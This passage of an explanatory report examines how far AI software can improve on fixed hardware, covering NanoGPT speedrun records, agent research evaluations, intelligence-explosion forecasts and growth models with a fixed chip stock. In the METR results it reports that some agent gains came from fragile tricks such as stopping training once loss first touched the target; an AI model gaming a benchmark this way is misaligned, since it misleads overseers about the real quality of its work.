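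Fichte, Hecher and Szeider made a similar comparison in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020). SAT solvers are programs that search for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long list of logical conditions. The researchers ran new solvers on 20-year-old computers and 20-year-old solvers on new computers, and found that better software had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

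Software has improved far more slowly in linear programming, which finds the best way to meet a set of constraints, than in AI. Koch, Berthold, Pedersen and Vanaret (2022) compared solvers from about 2001 and 2020. Better software made them nine times faster, a gain of about 12 percent a year, and faster computers contributed another 20-fold, for a total of 180-fold. For problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, software contributed about 50-fold, or about 22 percent a year.

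Old machines could therefore have run much better software than they did. But programmers developed the new software on newer machines. Stockfish's developers, for instance, test proposed changes by having the program play thousands of games against itself. We can't tell from comparing old and new software on the same machine how much of the improvement people would have found with only the old computers.

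### Eight chips and one small model

The contest to train NanoGPT comes closer to research on fixed hardware. Contestants compete to train a model in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips, until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. The model has about 124 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Contestants may change the model's design, the training method and the code, but not the chips, the training text or the target loss.

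| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8-fold |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31-fold |
| October 2026, before Brunborg's entry | 39.9 seconds | 68-fold |
| October 2026, after Brunborg's entry | 6.7 seconds | 403-fold |

Contestants made most of the early progress by adopting methods that others had already published. Cunningham and Shetty report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) that one bundle of known techniques made training 32 percent faster and a newly released software library made it 30 percent faster. An original invention, the Muon optimizer, cut training time by 21 percent. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Developers have since used Muon in models as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

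Later improvements were mostly small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 with rough estimates of the time each saved. Changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and better engineering saved about nine. The largest savings, about four seconds each, came from varying how much of the preceding text the model uses and how much text it processes at once.

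Then one entry made training six times as fast. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the method, which gives the model hints retrieved from short sequences of text called n-grams. The gain exceeded all the others since the start of 2025 combined. A large model has probably learned many such sequences already, so the method may save much less in a frontier training run. Still, the result shows that two years of intense competition had not exhausted the possible software improvements on eight chips.

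Contestants could use other chips for their experiments, but the most successful ones didn't need many. Two of them told METR that they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That may hold only for models this small, which train in minutes or seconds.

### Is it 700-fold or 28-fold?

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold reduction from 2019 to 2026 in the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss on the same hardware. This relies on an estimate of how long the old method would take on H100s, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Google chips of the time. The figure dates from when the contest record was about 86 seconds, and Brunborg's time is one-thirteenth of that.

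Part of the 700-fold gain comes from getting the same chips to perform more operations per second, for example by using less precise numbers. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, by one of the researchers behind the LSTM and Transformer experiments, counts only the reduction in operations needed. It estimates that reduction at about 1.61-fold a year, or 28-fold over seven years.

Andrej Karpathy, who led some of the best-known efforts to reproduce GPT-2, calculates that training a model as good as the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026 (post quoted in Willison 2026). Better chips account for part of this 600-fold reduction. If the price of a computing operation fell about tenfold, as *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates for 2019 to 2024, software would account for the remaining factor of about 60.

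On a fixed set of chips, doing fewer operations and doing them faster are equally useful today, but gains from faster execution run out once the code uses the chips' full capacity. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours and its code uses half of that capacity. Perfect code would finish in 50 hours, the minimum for that algorithm on those chips. A new algorithm that needed a hundredth of the operations would finish in one hour, even if its code still used only half the capacity.

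Cunningham and colleagues use such ceilings to explain why AI progress may come in spurts. AI systems may be especially good at improving chip code, because testing each change takes few resources, but those gains would soon run out. Progress can also stall when AI improves only one part of a process. If the 100-hour run has two stages of 50 hours each, making one of them ten times as fast reduces the total to 55 hours, and making it infinitely fast would reduce the total only to 50.

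Using less precise numbers lets a chip do more operations per second, up to a limit set by its circuits. An H100 can do about twice as many with eight-bit numbers as with sixteen-bit ones. The contestants already use eight-bit numbers for part of the computation, so they already have much of that gain.

### What AI agents have found

AI systems helped with four of the contest's first 77 records, but their contributions were small. One sped up training by about 1.2 percent by replacing slow loops with library calls, and another gained about 0.9 percent by combining two operations on the chip. In June 2026, a research system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*.

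Agents have done better in a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, and where the goal is to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which coding agents made about 10,000 training runs. They reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining published methods, but when the company required them to try only new ideas, they couldn't improve on the starting method.

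The company then tested 18 models in 153 attempts, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Each attempt used eight Nvidia H200 chips, and some lasted more than a week. The human record had improved a lot by then. Claude Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap between the starting method and that record, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent. Fable 5 made about half of its progress on the first day and the rest over almost eight more days.

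METR summarises this kind of flattening with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers would make the same improvement. The agent is the better choice below that budget, and people are above it. In July 2026 METR published results for six models that had started from the March record. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100s for its experiments.

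GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, respectively. The contest's maintainer judged that only 50 to 60 percent of these gains were good enough to keep. Some of the rest came from fragile tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the loss first reached the target.

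The horizons depend heavily on METR's estimate that each 1 percent improvement takes $2,500 of human labour. If the figure is $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Brunborg's entry also shows why assuming a steady rate can mislead. At METR's rate, making training six times as fast would take about 178 successive 1 percent improvements and cost about $445,000.

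The measure no longer works for newer models on some problems. On four of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the human experts at lower cost, and the experts never caught up within the budgets tested. But the tasks are short, so we can't tell from them who would be ahead after a year of work.

### Low-hanging apples

Cunningham and Shetty explain the flattening by comparing research to picking apples. A robot picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

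share of apples left = λ × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

Here *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which they find the remaining apples within their reach. The first term counts low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose an agent can find 40 percent of the possible improvements to a program, and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do.

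| Spending | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is about $5,100, but a sensible laboratory would switch to people after about $1,800, because beyond that point another dollar spent on the agent yields less improvement than a dollar spent on people. Running a second copy of the agent would help little, since it can find only the same improvements. In the standard growth model, by contrast, more copies always add to research effort.

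A better model can reach higher, so each new generation brings another burst of improvements. In the version of the model for AI that improves itself, the next generation's reach depends on how many apples people and agents have picked so far. With no help from people, progress sustains itself if

*f*(λ) × β > 1

where *f*(λ) is how densely the apples grow at the robot's current height, and β is how much reach each extra apple adds. If there are few improvements just beyond the current model's reach, the process stops, even though many remain higher up.

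Nobody has measured that density across AI research. *Infrathon* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up AI software, suggests that it differs between kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were each given either one long attempt or several short ones with the same total chip time, and only the best short attempt counted. The long attempt won nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On individual chip routines, the best of four short attempts did about as well. Agents seem to exhaust the easy gains in a small routine quickly but can keep building on their earlier work in a larger system.

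### How much room is left?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that software could become about ten trillion times more efficient (13 orders of magnitude). They reach this figure in three steps.

1. A human brain does about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime.
2. They assumed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29. If each operation were as useful as one in the brain, matching human learning would save five orders of magnitude.
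3. Human learning is far from ideal, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution did not design brains for AI research. Better data and algorithms might add another four to 12 orders of magnitude.

The total room for improvement is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. Steady growth would eventually use up even this much room. If efficiency tripled every year, 13 orders of magnitude would run out in about 27 years.

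Only the first five orders of magnitude are based on something that exists, the human brain, and even those are uncertain. The figure of 10^24 operations assumes that brain activity is equivalent to about 10^15 computer operations a second for 30 years, but nobody knows the true rate. If it were 100 times higher, the gap would shrink from five orders of magnitude to three. A large language model can also reproduce far more facts than any person, so the two kinds of learning don't produce the same result.

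A child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model usually starts from random numbers. Researchers could in principle copy whatever makes the brain learn efficiently, but finding it might take an enormous number of experiments. A method that suits neurons might also run poorly on an H100, because the brain stores and processes information in the same place, while a chip spends much of its time moving data to and from memory.

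The estimate of a further four to 12 orders of magnitude is mostly judgement. Forethought says that estimating the gains beyond human learning involves a fair amount of guesswork and leaves a "massive remaining uncertainty". The comparison with human learning is good evidence that today's software is far from its limit, but little evidence of where that limit is.

### Three years of progress in one

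Davidson and Houlden use a similar estimate to forecast how large a software intelligence explosion would be. Their scenario begins when AI systems provide the 900-fold increase in research labour that Forethought's interviewees had imagined, but compute then stays constant. They draw three numbers at random from wide ranges:

- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
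- The returns to software research, *r*, start between 0.4 and 3.6.
- Software can improve by another six to 16 orders of magnitude. As it approaches that limit, *r* falls steadily to zero.

One estimate gives about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, when chips and software each contributed about half. With chips fixed, software has to supply all of it, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software gains, or a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute.

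The 60 percent forecast depends little on whether research accelerates. If progress stayed at its starting pace, three years of progress would fit into one year whenever that pace was at least six times the old one. Davidson and Houlden assume a starting pace between 2 and 32 times the old one, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the chance of reaching six follows from that range.

| Amount of AI progress | Davidson and Houlden's forecast | Chance if the starting pace never changed and software had no limit |
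|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | about 60% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | about 20% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months | about 40% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | about 10% | 0% |

Acceleration matters much more for the four-month forecasts. It also matters for ten years of progress in one year, because that takes ten orders of magnitude, more than software could gain in many of the simulations. The match in the table's second row is therefore partly due to acceleration and the limit on software gains offsetting each other.

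The starting speed-up is the weakest part of the 60 percent forecast because it comes largely from surveys of researchers and rough calculations. If the range for the speed-up were 1 to 16 instead of 2 to 32, the chance of starting at least six times as fast would fall from 60 to 35 percent. Davidson and Houlden also assume an elasticity of substitution of one between research labour and experiment compute, so a shortage of experiments never caps the pace. The earlier example with ρ at −0.4 had a cap of 5.7 times today's pace, which would fall just short of the six needed.

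They also assume that software gains are as useful as the extra compute they replace, which may not hold for methods that need larger training runs. In their simulations, the company never pauses for people to check that its new systems are safe. But they don't model entirely new kinds of AI, which could make progress faster than in any of the simulations.

Some forecasters expect less progress than Davidson and Houlden do, and others expect it to come faster. According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude, or about a year's worth of progress. *AI 2027* has a faster median forecast than about 80 percent of Davidson and Houlden's simulations. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. Their broader conclusion, that software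 alone could produce several years of progress in one, is plausible if fully automated research starts many times faster.

### Limits that depend on the chips

The energy efficiency of chips also has a physical limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and at room temperature one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten erasures per operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, so they could become about three million times as energy-efficient. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed this limit.

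They expect current chip technology to account for only about a 200-fold part of that gain. They also estimate that the world could make enough chips to use 300,000 times as much energy as AI chips do now, and far more with solar power collected in space.

None of this room for improvement is available on an unchanged machine. Software can reduce the number of operations a task needs, but the chip's circuits largely determine how much energy each operation takes. Even replacing every chip with a more efficient one of the same speed would only lower the electricity bill.

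## Would better software on fixed hardware raise economic output?

Suppose AI researchers make the software in the 10,000-chip data centre ten times as efficient over two years, so the same chips can do ten times as much AI work. A hairdresser in the same town still cuts one person's hair at a time, the bakery still has two ovens, and a medicine the AI systems designed still has to go through trials. Economic output rises only to the extent that the extra AI work helps people produce more of what they want to buy.

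Output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Knowledge can grow quickly while output barely changes. A proof of a famous conjecture adds to mathematics, but it may never affect what anyone buys or sells. Even useful software can count for less in GDP as it gets cheaper. If the price of an AI service falls by 90 percent and customers use five times as much of it, they spend half as much on it, and its next improvement counts for less in GDP.

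Computers have already improved far more than productivity has. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that each of us has 100 million times as many transistors on our desk as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. American economic growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years.

### Chips compared with land

A fixed input need not stop growth if technology keeps raising its yield. In 1817, David Ricardo expected the limited supply of good land to end growth. A growing population would have to farm worse and worse land, rents would rise, and profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest. He thought better farming could delay this but not prevent it. Malthus likewise expected population growth to use up every gain in food. Both underestimated how much more food the same land could produce. American farmers now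 harvest more than six times as much maize per acre as they did in the 1930s.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work out how much a fixed input such as land would slow an economy in which machines can do all the work. If other inputs are poor replacements for land, growth eventually stops. In a milder case, other inputs can make up for land well enough that its share of income stays constant, and

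growth rate of output = growth rate of technology / land's share of income

Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income today. If their share were 5 percent, a 1 percent annual improvement in technology would make output grow by 20 percent a year, because people invest part of each gain in more machines, which raise output again.

A fixed supply of chips would probably slow growth much more than a fixed supply of land does. If chips did all the thinking that people are now paid for, half of all income might go to the chips' owners. The same 1 percent improvement would then support growth of only 2 percent a year.

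### When software makes up for missing chips

In Trammell and Korinek's formula, technology raises the yield of every input. To see what better AI software does alone, suppose that it raises only the yield of the chips:

*Y* = (*A* × *Z*)^θ × *K*^(1−θ)

Here *Y* is output, *A* is software efficiency, *Z* is the fixed stock of chips, and *K* is all other capital, such as factories, vehicles and power stations. The exponent θ is the share of income that chips earn. The formula leaves out human labour, so it describes an economy in which AI and machines do all the work. Since *Z* never changes,

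growth rate of *Y* = θ × growth rate of *A* + (1−θ) × growth rate of *K*

If firms invest a constant share of output, other capital eventually grows as fast as output. Replacing the growth rate of *K* with that of *Y* gives

growth rate of *Y* = growth rate of *A*

In the long run, output therefore grows at the same rate as software efficiency, whatever share of income goes to the chips' owners. If efficiency grows by 5 percent a year, so does output. If efficiency keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year, output growth also falls towards zero. If efficiency reaches a ceiling, output levels off too.

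Reaching the long run can take a very long time, though. The table shows what happens if software efficiency doubles once and then stays the same, in an economy that was not growing before and where capital wears out at 5 percent a year.

| Chips' share of income (θ) | Rise in output at once | After 10 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 41% | 54% | 83% | 100% |
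| 10 percent | 7% | 11% | 23% | 100% |

AI investment is approaching 1 percent of world output, so the second row is closer to today's economy. Most of the benefit from better software would come only after firms built far more factories and vehicles, which would take centuries at their usual rate of investment.

The formula also gives absurd results when software improves quickly. Tadepalli's central estimate is that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient every year. If that continued, then by the formula the whole economy, including roads, farms and houses, would eventually grow 2.5-fold a year. This is because the formula assumes software can make up for a shortage of anything else.

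### When software can't replace the other inputs

Suppose instead that software and other capital are hard to substitute. Using the same kind of formula as for experiments and research labour,

*Y* = [θ(*A* × *Z*)^ρ + (1−θ)*K*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

with ρ below zero. As software efficiency rises, output approaches (1−θ)^(1/ρ) × *K*. Once software is abundant, output can grow only as fast as firms build other capital. Long-run growth therefore equals the growth rate of software efficiency or the fastest growth rate that investment can achieve, whichever is lower.

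For example, suppose an economy has capital worth 2.5 years of output, invests 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. Its capital grows by 3 percent a year. With equal weights and ρ at −1, unlimited software would double what the existing capital produces. Investment would also double, raising capital growth to 11 percent a year. That is very fast, but capital could not grow any faster however efficient software became.

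The limit is lower if investment can't increase some of the other inputs. For example, a nursery needs adults to look after small children, and the number of adults grows slowly. Economists study such limits by dividing the economy into tasks.

### Tasks that improve slowly

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a model where machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. They found that growth can explode if AI takes over every task. Otherwise, the sectors that are hard to improve limit growth, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises the result. This is a form of Baumol's cost disease, in which goods that get cheaper take up a shrinking share of spending, while services such as haircuts and nursing take up a growing share.

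Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links". They calculate how much GDP would rise if AI did some of today's work infinitely well and nothing else changed:

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here *s* is the share of GDP currently spent on the work, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The estimated share is about 2 percent for software and about a third for all the thinking work that AI might take over.

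| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from infinitely good software | Gain from infinitely good thinking work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, at which infinitely good thinking work would raise GDP by less than a fifth, equivalent to about nine years of ordinary growth. At 0.75, GDP would more than triple, equivalent to more than 60 years of growth. The estimate therefore depends heavily on one uncertain number. The calculation also holds technology constant outside the automated tasks, so it leaves out any medicines, crops or machines that AI might invent.

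Their history of the American economy helps explain how computers could improve so much while growth stayed near 2 percent. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, productivity growth since then would have been 87 percent lower.

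For these estimates, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge what share of each task was automated in different years, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines across private business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

Automating tasks would also work less well on a fixed stock of chips, because the same chips would be spread over more tasks, as in Tadepalli's laboratory. In a simplified version of Jones and Tonetti's model with σ at 0.5, if the share of tasks done by machines doubles and no machines are added, the effective amount of capital falls to a quarter. People gain because they can concentrate on fewer tasks. Software would have to become more efficient as AI took on more of the economy, or the chips would be spread too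 thinly.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches almost 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The faster scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so it is more useful as an extreme case than as a forecast.

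If people must always do 5 percent of the tasks and σ is 0.3, perfect machines for the other 95 percent would make output about 3.6 times as high. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year.

### Research that has to wait

Output also depends on research outside AI, much of which involves slow physical work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives the example of a cancer drug. Researchers look for a compound that blocks a harmful process in the body, then test it in cells, animals and people. If the design work takes two years and the tests take eight, AI that could design the drug in an afternoon would shorten the project from ten years to about eight.

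Jones's model treats research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. When machines get 1 percent better at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by 1 percent multiplied by the machines' share of the research budget. If that share is 30 percent, the gain is 0.3 percent. Because the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the share falls as the machines improve, so each further improvement helps less. Giving machines more of the tasks raises the share again.

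This applies more to some fields than to others. A better training method for a language model can be used soon after a successful experiment, while a new battery needs a factory. AI could also improve physical research, for example by choosing better compounds so that fewer trials fail. If nine in ten drug candidates fail in trials and AI cuts that to eight in ten, the same number of trials produces twice as many drugs. Even so, most fields seem likely to advance more slowly than AI software.

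### Better AI research without a better economy

AI systems might also get much better at AI research without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the technological feedback loop to continue.

In the model, broad capabilities accelerate only if the loop outweighs any decline in their gains from better algorithms. Suppose that each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 15 percent, but the boost that a given percentage improvement gives to broad capabilities shrinks by 19 percent. Algorithms then improve faster and faster, while the growth of broad capabilities slows by about 7 percent with each doubling.

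Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if AI surpasses people at optimising algorithms but lacks the data to surpass them at other practical work. A program's running time is easy to check, but it may take years to find out whether a teacher or manager made good decisions. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this division is too simple, because AI's narrow skills would probably include much of mathematics and programming, which have some economic value, and AI might later improve at work that is harder to check.

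Fixed hardware could make the gap wider. Training AI on easily checked problems and teaching it messier work through long trials both take chips, and a company that wants faster AI research has a reason to use its limited chips for the easily checked problems. But customers pay for broad capabilities, and a company that can't add chips would also want to earn as much as possible from each one.

### Is hardware the final limit?

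Growiec and colleagues argue that hardware and software are essential complements in any kind of production. They count muscles and machines as hardware, and include human thought in software. Harvesting with a tractor, for example, requires both the machine and a person or program to steer it. If all hardware stopped growing, output would have a ceiling, however good the software became. They think limited hardware was the main constraint on farming societies, where land and muscle power per worker hardly changed.

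The height of the ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution. Growiec and colleagues chose 0.83 because it made their model match American data from 1968 to 2019. With this elasticity and their other parameter values, running ten times as much software on the same hardware would raise output about 3.2-fold, a thousand times as much about 15-fold, and unlimited software about 60-fold. If output grew by 2 percent a year, a 60-fold rise would take more than 200 years, so even if the ceiling exists, it could be a long time before it matters.

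The physical argument for a ceiling is that every physical action needs energy. This limits how much matter people can move, but it is less clear that it limits the value of the result. For example, a pill that cures malaria can weigh the same as one that does nothing. The claim that software can't keep raising the value of a fixed amount of physical action is an economic assumption, and 50 years of American data can't show whether it holds forever.

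A halt in chip production alone would also be less severe than a halt in all hardware production. Growiec and colleagues expect AI eventually to take over all production, after which the economy would grow as fast as compute, perhaps by 20 to 30 percent a year. This conclusion assumes that chips remain a constant share of all machinery, so it does not imply zero growth if only the stock of chips is fixed. Under their equation, if firms stopped adding chips but kept adding lorries, pumps and power stations, output could grow for as long as better knowledge made the existing chips more useful. New robots would still need some of those chips' computing power to control them, though.

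### What happens when compute governs growth

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) also concludes that compute would set the pace of growth, without requiring other physical inputs. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of valuable work with finite compute, which he takes to include the energy and machines needed for physical jobs. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy and food production, logistics and science. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows.

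As compute becomes abundant, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. Output then approaches

*Y* = *a* × (compute + human work measured in compute)

where *a* is a constant. If replacing an accountant would take 50 chips, the accountant adds as much to output as 50 extra chips would. Since the number of people is limited, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. If compute stops growing, output stops growing too.

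This result depends on Restrepo's assumption that, as software improves, the compute needed for each kind of work falls for a while and then settles at a fixed minimum. Output could grow on the same chips while software was still approaching that minimum. Forethought's rough estimate of how far AI software could still improve would allow decades of such growth.

Restrepo adds science in a second version, in which a constant share of compute goes to research that raises the productivity of everything else. If compute grows at a steady rate *g*, output grows at

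*g* × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how much harder discoveries become. With β at 3, the value implied by the evidence that Jones and Tonetti use from Bloom and his co-authors, compute growth of 20 percent a year gives output growth of about 27 percent. When *g* is zero, this long-run growth rate is zero as well.

Output can keep rising forever even if its long-run growth rate is zero. With fixed compute, AI scientists are like the human laboratory that never hires anyone. They keep making discoveries, but each doubling of output takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If output starts by growing at 20 percent a year and β is 3, the first doubling takes about 12 years and the next takes about 93. Unlike the AI researchers in the technological feedback loop, Restrepo's scientists never come to need less compute once AI can do all the work.

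If compute stopped growing soon, the world might not have enough of it to reach Restrepo's AI economy. The 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 can perform about 2 × 10^22 operations a second. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain, so those chips match between 20,000 and 2 million brains. The world has more than 3 billion workers. To do all their work on those chips, AI would have to use at least 1,500 times fewer operations than a brain. Even with the lower estimate of 10^15 that Forethought used, it would have to use about 150 times fewer. Software may well improve that much, but people would keep doing most of the world's work until it did.

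In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute will keep growing as he assumes. They agree that better algorithms can replace compute, but expect algorithms to reach limits too. They also point out that AI can be capable of doing a job and still cost too much. One study they cite estimated that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. On fixed hardware, new supply would no longer lower chip prices, so software would have to bring down those costs.

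### Forecasts of economic growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, economists Moll and Imas (2026) answer "probably not". They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing very rapidly, but consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent, at least twice the usual American rate, a much more reasonable baseline.

They recommend first asking how rich a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7 percent a year. One that grows 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. This arithmetic is useful, but sounding extreme isn't evidence against a result. Someone in 1750 would probably have found today's incomes just as hard to believe.

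Their main argument is that double-digit growth needs five things to happen together:

- AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces, instead of turning to goods and services that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Customers have to be able to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it.
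- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.
- AI has to automate research and make technology advance explosively.

Moll has bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. A bet on growth below 10 percent would be riskier.

Moll and Imas quote several people who expect much faster growth. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said AI could raise growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, but two doublings over the decade would need only about 15 percent a year.

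In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30 percent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti because he or she expects automation to arrive earlier than they allow, and AI to be general enough to take over the tasks that would otherwise become weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these weak links.

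| Source | Growth rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, if past patterns continue | 2.5% | By 2075 |
| Moll and Imas | 4 to 5% | Next 10 to 15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, if all machines improve like computers | Almost 10% | By 2040 |
| Amodei | 10 to 15% | Not given |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | The coming decade |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% | By 2040 |

The argument about generality is a good reply to forecasts based on past automation. A combine harvester can only harvest crops, while one AI model can already do many kinds of office work. But generality helps less with tasks that need human contact, a legal signature or several years of clinical trials. It would also be less useful on fixed hardware, since a system that can do any job still needs chips for each job it does.

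None of these forecasts assumes a fixed stock of chips, which matters most for the high forecasts. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, so Moll and Imas's fifth condition may not be necessary in an ordinary economy. But that result depends on machines building more machines, including the chips that control them. If the number of chips were fixed, double-digit growth would have to come from better software and from discoveries made through automated research in the rest of the economy.

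## What changes when growth pays for more hardware?

Suppose the owners of the 10,000-chip data centre can now buy more chips. If the centre earns enough in a year to buy 1,000, it can run 100 more AI researchers as soon as the chips arrive. The new researchers improve the software, customers pay more for it, and the owners can afford more chips the following year. A farming village's surplus also supported more people who could come up with ideas, but the village had to wait for children to grow up.

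The return on each chip could be very high. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker, which could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. At $20, each hour of work would pay for ten hours of chip time. Competition among a growing number of AI workers would shrink the margin, but companies would have a reason to keep buying chips until it was gone.

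A growing stock of chips matters most if the returns to software research, *r*, are below one, because research on fixed hardware then slows down. Suppose *r* is 0.5, so that each doubling of software efficiency takes four times as much cumulative research as the one before. If the number of chips doubles every year and software efficiency also doubles, the supply of research quadruples, which is just enough to keep the pace. In general, if researchers don't duplicate one another's work and *r* is below one, then in the long run

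growth rate of software efficiency = *r* / (1 − *r*) × growth rate of the chip stock

When *r* is 0.8, software grows four times as fast as the chip stock. Progress that would have kept slowing on fixed hardware instead settles at a steady percentage rate. It doesn't accelerate unless the chip stock's growth speeds up. Slower chip growth slows software in proportion, as in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues.

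### Two early models

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, calculated what would happen if people spent a fixed sum every year on computers that could do computer science. His calculation starts when $100 million buys enough computing power to match the whole community of computer scientists, which he expected in about 2025. Spending is $10 million a year. If *c* is the size of the community, including the machines, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, then

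d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

growth rate of *x* = *A* × *c*

*R* is yearly spending in units of $100 million. Solomonoff set *A* so that the original community halves the cost of computing every four years. A community twice as large halves it in two years, so a fixed budget of $10 million a year buys more and more machine scientists. At that budget, *c* becomes infinite after about 11 years. This takes 4.6 years with ten times the budget and 21.5 years with a tenth of it.

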